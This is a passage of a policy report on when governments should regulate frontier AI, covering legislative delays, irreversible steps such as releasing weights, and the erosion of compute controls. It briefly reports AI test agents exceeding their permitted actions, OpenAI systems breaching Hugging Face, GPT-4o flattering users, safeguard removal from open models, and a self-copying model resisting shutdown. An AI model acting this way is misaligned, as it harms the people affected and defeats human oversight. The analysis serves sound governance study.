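California's twelve months somewhat understate how long the process took, because its legislature had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, the state took about 23 months to get a frontier AI law into force. All three figures also come from bills that passed, so they exclude the stalled federal bills, which have no total time yet.

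Models change a lot over such periods. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the best FrontierMath score was about 40 percent. By September 2026 it was 94 percent, and the law was still more than three months from taking effect. If a frontier model becomes ordinary within about a year, the EU's 63 months cover five generations of frontier models. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR found for Anthropic, a law that takes one year now spans as much change as a two-year law did before.

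After passing a law, a government still needs people to use it. New York's new AI office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal in November, less than two months before the deadline for large developers to register. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, Parekh reports, and the EU appointed its scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026.

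Some of the delay is deliberate. New York gave companies a year to prepare after the governor signed the law, and a legislature in a hurry could give them a month. Even with one month, New York's law would have taken about ten months from introduction to taking effect, so news of a danger six months away would still have come too late.

### When governments moved fast

Governments can act much more quickly than these figures suggest. After its agents did things they weren't meant to do, the UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and rethought how it designed them. By October 1, less than two months after reporting the incident, it could resume most of its testing.

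California acted nearly as quickly. In August, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and on September 29 he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 15. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

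The EU's AI law has been slow, but the EU made one addition to it fairly quickly. While postponing the high-risk rules, it banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice. The ban applies from December 2026, about half a year after the EU adopted it.

The British institute was changing its own tests, and Bonta already had the power to investigate and sue. The EU added one narrow ban to a bill already in progress. None of them had to create a new authority first, so these cases support Rinehart's argument for waiting, but only where officials already have the powers they would need.

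### The case that the important news is slow

Sceptics of early regulation can reply that the speed of AI progress is the wrong thing to focus on. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organizations can adapt. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) made the general case earlier, comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

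They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents. This gap is a fair reason not to rely too heavily on Todd's scores, since FrontierMath problems have known answers. The lack of large effects on jobs or output so far also fits their view.

If they are right, a legislature has more time, because many harms will spread only as fast as companies, schools and hospitals adopt the technology. Taking two years to pass a law on AI in hiring may be tolerable. But the evidence will also arrive slowly. Some of it will come only from real use, as in the models where society learns by doing, and a legislature that waits a year to find out how AI affects the labor market will probably know little more at the end of it. Anyone who recommends waiting should therefore expect a long wait and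 say what would end it.

Kapoor and colleagues themselves recommend acting, by reforming institutions and making societies more resilient. They also plan to test repeatedly whether AI can automate AI research, to get early warning if it can.

Their argument is most persuasive about harms that depend on widespread adoption. OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, and that didn't require hospitals or schools to reorganize around AI first. An attack on the power grid is an intermediate case, because a person with a chatbot's plan still needs equipment, skill and perhaps accomplices. One of the facts a government would most like to know is how much protection those obstacles give, and it can't safely find out by waiting for an attack.

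## Which steps in AI development cannot be undone?

Waiting for better evidence about AI does the most harm if developers meanwhile do things that no later law can reverse. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes fifteen ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI and grades each as almost impossible to reverse, difficult to reverse, or reversible. He has in mind a demanding form of restraint, in which countries would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centers and inspect one another. Barnett bases this plan on a proposed international agreement that he co-wrote, and he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt to frontier development.

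| Barnett's grade | How governments could lose the power to restrain AI |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep improving; a new approach needs far less training compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
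| Reversible | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe or substantially help build another model that could. The term also covers a model that someone could modify to do either.

The grades are one researcher's judgments, and they measure only how hard a step is to undo, not how likely or harmful it is. They also rest on the assumption that a government may one day want to stop or steer training. Barnett says his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much less certainty, such as those relying on liability or company reports. A legislator who only ever wants disclosure laws therefore loses less by waiting than the table suggests.

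### Releasing a model

The hardest step to reverse would be releasing a dangerous AI system that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet. He thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centers are shielded against the pulses.

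Publishing a model's weights is almost as hard to undo, and developers do it routinely. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who downloads them can make more copies offline, so nobody can trace every copy. In 2023 Meta tried to take down model weights that had begun to spread. A few months later Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. Takedowns still have some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many casual malicious users can't easily find a model once hosting sites remove it.

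People can also alter their copies of open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is already substantial evidence of harm: people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers can limit a released model's dangerous capabilities by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. This has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of biological weapons, but one attempt with an OpenAI model didn't work. It is also unclear whether filtering can remove hacking skills without removing the closely related skills that defenders need.

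The choice between a closed and an open release has the same structure as the choice about the wild valley. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take an open model back. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

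### Why running a model takes so few chips

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the finished model. Training needs more chips because it processes trillions of words of text, while a running model produces one piece of a word at a time.

A single chip that performs a hundred trillion operations a second would need 32,000 years for a large training run, but it could run a finished model quickly. Producing a piece of a word takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights therefore needs 200 billion operations per piece, and the chip could in principle produce 500 pieces a second. Memory is the tighter limit, because the chips have to hold the whole model. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, have just enough memory for a one-terabyte model.

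A government that wants to prevent training has to watch a fairly small number of very large data centers. Once people have a model, stopping them from running it means finding every small cluster that could hold the file. Barnett concludes that governments should stop anyone from training dangerous models, because controlling the models' use afterwards would be much harder.

However, a few chips are not enough to serve a million customers. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest open models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now limits most of the danger to well-resourced groups. That protection may not last long for any given level of capability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

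### Training a dangerous model

Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the training of a dangerous model even if its developer never releases it. The developer can delete the weights, but it can't prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy. Training a frontier model involves many copies on different chips, and engineers save further copies along the way. Even with tamper-proof records, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this most easily because it has the hardware.

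This matters most for an agreement between countries that distrust each other. If the United States trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, China would still have reason to suspect that a copy existed and to build its own. The problem is much smaller for a government worried only about misuse by the public, because criminals can't use a model that stays locked away. Barnett's grade therefore depends heavily on his assumption that restraint must be international and verifiable.

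Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A government that wants to prevent dangerous models from ever existing therefore has to set limits on training well below the point where models might become dangerous, which also rules out some harmless models.

### Publishing a method

A published training method can't be recalled either, because other researchers have already learned it. Its effects can also last longer than those of a released model, because frontier models are soon surpassed, while a good method can improve every later model, including ones that developers train in secret. Barnett rates continued progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse, since that progress keeps lowering the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

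He is somewhat more optimistic about methods for training one model across many small sites, which he grades as difficult to reverse. Frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on them. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that such training produces. The methods would still be public, but using them secretly would be harder.

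Keeping a method secret is less effective than keeping weights secret, because someone else may have the same idea. Secrecy might still delay others. Barnett thinks relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, which would make limits on research easier to enforce. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

### The spread of chips

Chips are easier to control than weights or methods because nobody can copy them, and governments can seize them. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers, and a few factories make nearly all of the best chips. But chips are spreading, legally and illegally. Barnett cites US criminal charges from March 2026 over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China, and a US decision in May to let ten Chinese firms buy H200 chips.

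The number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. If the world had ten million AI chips and governments tracked 99 percent of them, someone who managed to use the other 100,000 together could still train a frontier model. Barnett thinks very wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible, while governments could recover chips from hidden facilities with enough political support. The problem also shrinks slightly over time because chips eventually fail or become outdated, whereas a copy of a model's weights can last indefinitely.

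### Dependence on AI

Society's growing dependence on AI could make restrictions difficult even if they remain technically possible. People who use AI at work, or as a companion, may oppose losing it, and armed forces may refuse to give it up. Investors are also paying for data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, though he adds that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI.

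Dependence on AI makes it harder to withdraw existing models than to halt the training of new ones. A small business that does its accounts with a chatbot can keep using it when a government forbids the next training run. Barnett's plan lets people keep using existing models partly for this reason. The owners of a half-built data center might still lose a great deal from a halt.

Firms seem able to switch models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that American companies are moving some work to Chinese models to save money. One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company that can switch could probably cope if one model disappeared. Whether it could go back to working without AI is a separate question, similar to the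 one facing Acemoglu and Lensman's schools.

People come to rely on things that help them, so dependence also reflects benefits. A government that counts dependence only as a loss of control will overstate the case for acting early.

### Access that a company can withdraw

A company can reverse a release most easily when it keeps the model's weights on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't make users switch to it.

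A company that controls access to its model can also watch for misuse and ban individual users. It can withdraw the model if it notices a problem and is willing to act, but that won't repair harm already done. It also has to keep the weights from being stolen, because a thief can publish them.

Even a perfectly guarded model gives only temporary protection if another developer soon publishes one with the same abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates how long that takes for hacking. It compares Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far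 as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

| What the test measured | Date of estimate | How far open models lagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is still closing. AISI's figures on hacking show open models catching up from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag in general capability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four months in the first part of 2026. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos model made in April. The US government's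 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

A lag of about half a year gives people time to repair software before the same abilities become available without safeguards, and they may need all of it. In October, Epoch AI reported that the newer GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox by analyzing repairs that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

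### What open release is worth

Open models also make some safety research possible, because studying how a model works internally often requires its weights. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers examine a model close to the frontier, and AISI uses open weights in some of its safety work. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to an outside company, and speakers of less common languages can adapt one that its developer would never have adapted for them. Open models also put downward pressure on the prices of closed ones. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has never advocated banning open ones.

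Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

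An open release should also be judged by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already do. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge before publishing it, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models. But leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). If thousands of people already have a model with a dangerous skill, publishing another with the same skill takes away very little of a government's control, even though nobody can recall the new model.

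Marginal risk can mislead when releases follow one another quickly. If each new open model is 2 percent more capable than the last, every release looks almost harmless, but after 35 of them capability has doubled. A developer therefore also needs a limit that doesn't change with what competitors release.

DeepSeek adopted both kinds of test in December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company may publish a model that is weaker than the best open model in each risk area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model that matches or beats the best open one needs further analysis and approval. If the model reaches the global frontier in a risk area, DeepSeek must also document that the model remains safely below fixed "red lines". The company tests these models without the safeguards its own service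 uses, since users who download the weights won't have them. The policy is voluntary, so DeepSeek could weaken it later.

### Was containment ever feasible?

Some writers think nobody could ever have contained AI. If they are right, governments never had the option of containing it, so they can't lose that option by waiting, and Barnett's reason for acting early does not hold.

The record of open releases gives this view some support. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so an American law can't prevent their release. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force its developers to close their models, but the releases have continued (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies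 from using Chinese open models. Such a ban would not affect copies outside those companies.

But the view is much more convincing for published models than for models that nobody has trained yet. Nobody can contain GLM-5.3 now, but a future model that needs 100,000 chips still depends on a few factories and some conspicuous data centers. Barnett also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. China's policy isn't settled either. In his July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Governments may keep some influence even after a release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints.

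Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same argument would have supported acting early in any previous year, and a government can't use it to tell whether that point has already passed.

Keeping the option to contain AI can be worthwhile even if a government isn't sure that containment is feasible. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI will prove too dangerous, and that stopping its development would then be worth 100. If keeping the power to stop it means giving up 1 today, a government should do so as long as it thinks containment has more than a 5 percent chance of working. If it means giving up 10, the chance has to be above 50 percent, and the sceptics' evidence could easily change the decision.

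## How fast does control of computing power lose its effect?

The easiest way for a government to contain a model that hasn't been trained yet is to control the chips its developer would need. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute is easier to control than data, methods or finished models because large training runs use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count both chips and computing operations. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so 100,000 of them cost billions. Fewer than 20 factories can make them, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

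Control of computing power weakens as developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer chips. Officials could still watch the largest data centers, but developers would no longer need one to train a dangerous model. Estimates of the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a paper that appeared in its published form in 2025, model how cheaper training changes who can build what. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), which depends on hardware prices. That budget produces a model with performance p = f_a(b), which depends on the quality of the algorithms. Putting the two steps together gives

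p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, with 93 percent accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year on average.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of such improvements. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can reach higher levels than before.

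Suppose training a model with a certain dangerous skill costs $10 billion today, and the cost falls tenfold each year. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run can train such a model after one year, a company that spends $100 million after two, and a university laboratory that spends $1 million after four. By the fourth year, the first company's $1 billion buys a run that would have cost $10 trillion at the start. That company is still far ahead and may have discovered worse dangers, but the university can now train a model with the original dangerous skill.

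Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before others catch up a "critical period". A group with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level after about 2.1 years if the compute needed for that level falls 3-fold a year, one year if it falls 10-fold, and less than seven months if it falls 60-fold. The group would get there sooner if its compute were also growing.

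The leaders' advantage can also run out. Computers have recognized handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better digit reader. If a harmful skill has a similar ceiling, smaller groups will eventually match the leaders at it.

### What the estimates measure

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute it took to reach the same capability at different times. Their results vary partly because they count different stages of training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett works, also includes post-training, in which developers refine the model, for example by rewarding it for solving problems.

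The estimates also compare different models. MIRI uses models that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any before them, so its figure shows how fast a latecomer can catch up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers mainly the most capable models of their time and leaves out those trained on other models' outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess that includes all stages of training.

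| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, with 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, a best guess | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Lowest-compute models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

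Ho and colleagues first use three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much a model improves with more compute when the methods stay the same. Multiplying compute by e, about 2.7, raises capability by 0.168 units on their scale. Frontier models gain a further 0.297 units a year that added compute doesn't explain. Getting that yearly gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. The range around this estimate is wide because one Llama family gained much less from extra compute than the other two, and its results make methods look more important.

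MIRI's two figures come from the same data. The median across capability levels is 16-fold, while an average weighted by the author's judgment is 60-fold. For the following year, MIRI forecast about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would fall between 2 and 200.

Estimates are uncertain because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and models soon get nearly perfect scores on the benchmarks researchers use to compare them. Developers may also train models to do well on popular tests, which would exaggerate progress. Epoch AI found error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year across the studies it reviewed. The 3-fold figure is probably too low for today's models because it leaves out post-training, where developers have recently made large gains. The 60-fold figure may be closer to the speed at which followers catch up, but it covers only about two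 years.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of getting a given benchmark score from an AI has fallen by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. This is the cost of running a finished model, not of training one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75 percent score on a PhD-level science test, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 but only 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

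The cost of running models can fall while the compute needed to train them rises, for example when a company spends more on training to produce a small model that is cheap to run. Prices also drop when chips get cheaper or competition cuts profits. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove those two effects from price data and estimated algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A government therefore can't use the 13-fold figure to predict when a small cluster of chips will be able to train a dangerous model.

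### From 100,000 chips to 100

Suppose that training a model with a particular dangerous skill takes 100,000 chips today. The number of years until 100 chips are enough is the logarithm of the reduction, 1,000, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the number of chips needed falls each year. If that number falls 3-fold a year, it will take log 1,000 / log 3, or about 6.3 years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 100 are enough |
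|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A hundred chips fit in about a dozen servers, which a government would struggle to find.

These dates assume that the rate stays constant for years, that a training run takes as long as it does now, and that whoever owns the small cluster can get the latest methods and data. They also assume that chips don't improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. With that improvement included, 3-fold annual algorithmic progress would cut the cost of training a thousandfold in 5.1 years instead of 6.3.

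The most doubtful assumption is that new methods save the same proportion of compute in large and small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer cut the compute needed 6-fold in a tiny experiment and 26-fold in one 30 times larger. The paper attributes close to 90 percent of efficiency gains by 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to methods that help more in larger runs, and concludes that progress in small models has been far slower than researchers had assumed. If so, the number of chips needed may fall from 100,000 to 1,000 much faster than from 1,000 to 10.

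Better data may account for much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that changes in design alone could explain so much, and thinks most of the progress may have come from cleaner, better-targeted training data. If so, a small group that knows the design of a frontier model but can't get comparable data would catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

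### Would limiting compute also slow the research?

If researchers needed enormous experiments to invent better methods, a limit on compute would also slow the progress that makes the limit less effective. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how many operations and how much hardware the original experiments for each one used.

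Many of the 36 algorithmic innovations Barnett studied needed little computing power. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, trained all its models on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although testing them could still require many chips. Barnett found that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

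The study counts only the compute that researchers reported in papers about successful ideas. It leaves out most failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so it may understate how much compute the search for new methods takes. But researchers under a cap could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so the cap might block fewer innovations than Barnett calculated.

The compute needed to develop new methods is also growing. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues until 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100 chips and 10^24 operations. Caps at those levels might slow progress, and they would be only 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

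Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments with small language models. Some methods worked well at every size they tried and together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Others helped mainly in large models and made the smallest ones worse. Limits on hardware would slow progress on the methods that mainly help large models more than on those that work at every size.

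*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is more optimistic about limits on compute. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute developers use for experiments, and that ideas may get harder to find. Under these assumptions, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If a government halved the growth rate of experimental compute, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow half as fast. But the paper's main model assumes that research labor doesn't limit progress, so it can't show what would happen if AI systems did much more research with the same chips.

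These findings are compatible, because a single successful experiment can use little compute while the search that leads to it uses a lot. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. A strict cap on compute would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress, but a cap that blocks only the largest training runs would not affect most of it.

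### How developers can stay below a threshold

Most legal thresholds count only the operations used in training. A model can often solve harder problems if it spends longer reasoning about each one, trying several approaches and checking its work. Barnett warns that enough reasoning at run time could make a model dangerous even if its training stayed below the threshold. Governments might then have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them. But if reaching dangerous capabilities this way takes a lot of compute, it may be practical only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

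Developers can also save compute by training a model on a stronger model's answers. When researchers trained smaller models on the answers of DeepSeek's R1, one with 32 billion weights scored 62 percent on the PhD-level science test, compared with R1's 71.5 percent, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 34 percent. Epoch AI roughly guesses that copying a model this way can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That is enough to bring some training runs below a threshold, even when the model being copied was trained above it. The leading companies can limit copying by keeping their strongest models to themselves or a few customers.

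Distributed training makes large runs easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart describe splitting a run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 percent, they think a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. Each site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centers worldwide already have enough power. The run's total operations would still exceed the threshold, so an honest developer would have to report it. But the EU and the United States have relied on developers or cloud companies to report compute, and Ansari finds that neither has set up an independent technical way to check the figures.

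Some specialized models are trained with far too little compute to reach a regulatory threshold. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues point out that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Lowering the threshold for general-purpose models enough to include these tools would also cover a great many harmless models.

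### Why governments may keep some control

The best argument for continuing to regulate compute is the performance effect. The largest developers will usually discover new dangers first, and they keep spending more on compute. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In an earlier essay, written after DeepSeek released R1, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms tend to increase spending because they make large training runs more rewarding. A rule aimed at the biggest developers can therefore stay useful even when many others can train models that match earlier frontier models.

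Such a rule gives governments warning of new dangers but doesn't stop them from spreading. Heim and Pilz say that oversight of large developers can address the worst risks "at least for a time". People can use that time to fix software, but biological threats may be harder to defend against, because even a very good model may not find a cure for a poison that a weaker one designed. In their 2025 version, Pilz and colleagues advise governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available, and in some cases to intervene in their spread.

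Governments can also update a threshold if the law allows it. The EU's AI Act provides for updates but has no automatic formula for them, as Ansari notes. Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold of 10^26 operations meant to cover only the frontier should rise to about 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. A threshold meant to keep covering the same capability should fall to 10^24 over the same period if algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for that capability 10-fold a year. This difference in purpose explains why Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold while Barnett says that thresholds will have to come down.

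Lowering the threshold works only up to a point, because each reduction brings in smaller developers and more harmless projects, and hidden runs become harder to find. Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could eventually train a dangerous model.

Chip production remains highly concentrated, so controlling computing power is most effective for the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Governments that control the supply of advanced chips can still limit who builds a data center on that scale. They have less control over chips that companies have already sold. If algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year, then two years from now someone with 1,000 untracked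 chips could do what takes 100,000 today.

Controls on compute therefore limit AI less each year, though they weaken more slowly for the largest new models than for capabilities that already exist. The rate is disputed, and it matters a great deal to a legislature deciding whether to wait. New York's RAISE Act will have taken about 22 months from introduction to enforcement. Over that time, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 13,000 if the requirement fell 3-fold a year, 1,500 at 10-fold, or 55 at 60-fold. Inspectors could still look for a data center with 13,000 chips, but they would struggle to find 55, which would fit in seven servers.

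## How hard is it to undo AI regulation?

Governments have a reason to regulate early because their control over computing power weakens each year. How strong that reason is depends partly on what happens if an early law turns out to be a mistake. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001; journal article 2004) treats a law as an investment. A legislature pays to make the law now, hopes for benefits later and can choose when to act. It doesn't know in advance how useful the law will be, and it can't recover the cost if the law proves useless.

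According to Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, this model favors delay to the extent that lawmakers cannot recover what they spend on the law, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law's value is rising over time, and its immediate benefits are small.

Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. A safety law may well be worth more once models are more capable, but models are also becoming harder to oversee, so waiting may not reduce the uncertainty. A disclosure law also has an immediate benefit, because it produces information as soon as companies comply. Parisi and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model, in which the legislature learns from putting the law into effect.

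Fagan and Khan add a reason to act early. In their model, a crisis may arrive at any time. Lawmakers announce when a protective rule will begin, and citizens decide how much to spend on precautions that make the rule work better. The later the rule begins, the less they spend, because the crisis may come before the rule does. Lawmakers should therefore act sooner than they would if that spending were fixed. Similarly, an AI developer might hire safety staff this year if it expects an audit law next year, but not if it expects one in 2035. Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing, which is not always true of regulators and companies.

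### What repeal leaves behind

The sunk cost in Parisi and colleagues' model is the cost of making the law. For AI, other losses are probably much larger. Suppose a country requires a license to release a frontier model, then abolishes the requirement three years later. Four things might outlast the decision that the law was a mistake:

- **The text.** The requirement stays in force until the legislature finds the votes to remove it.
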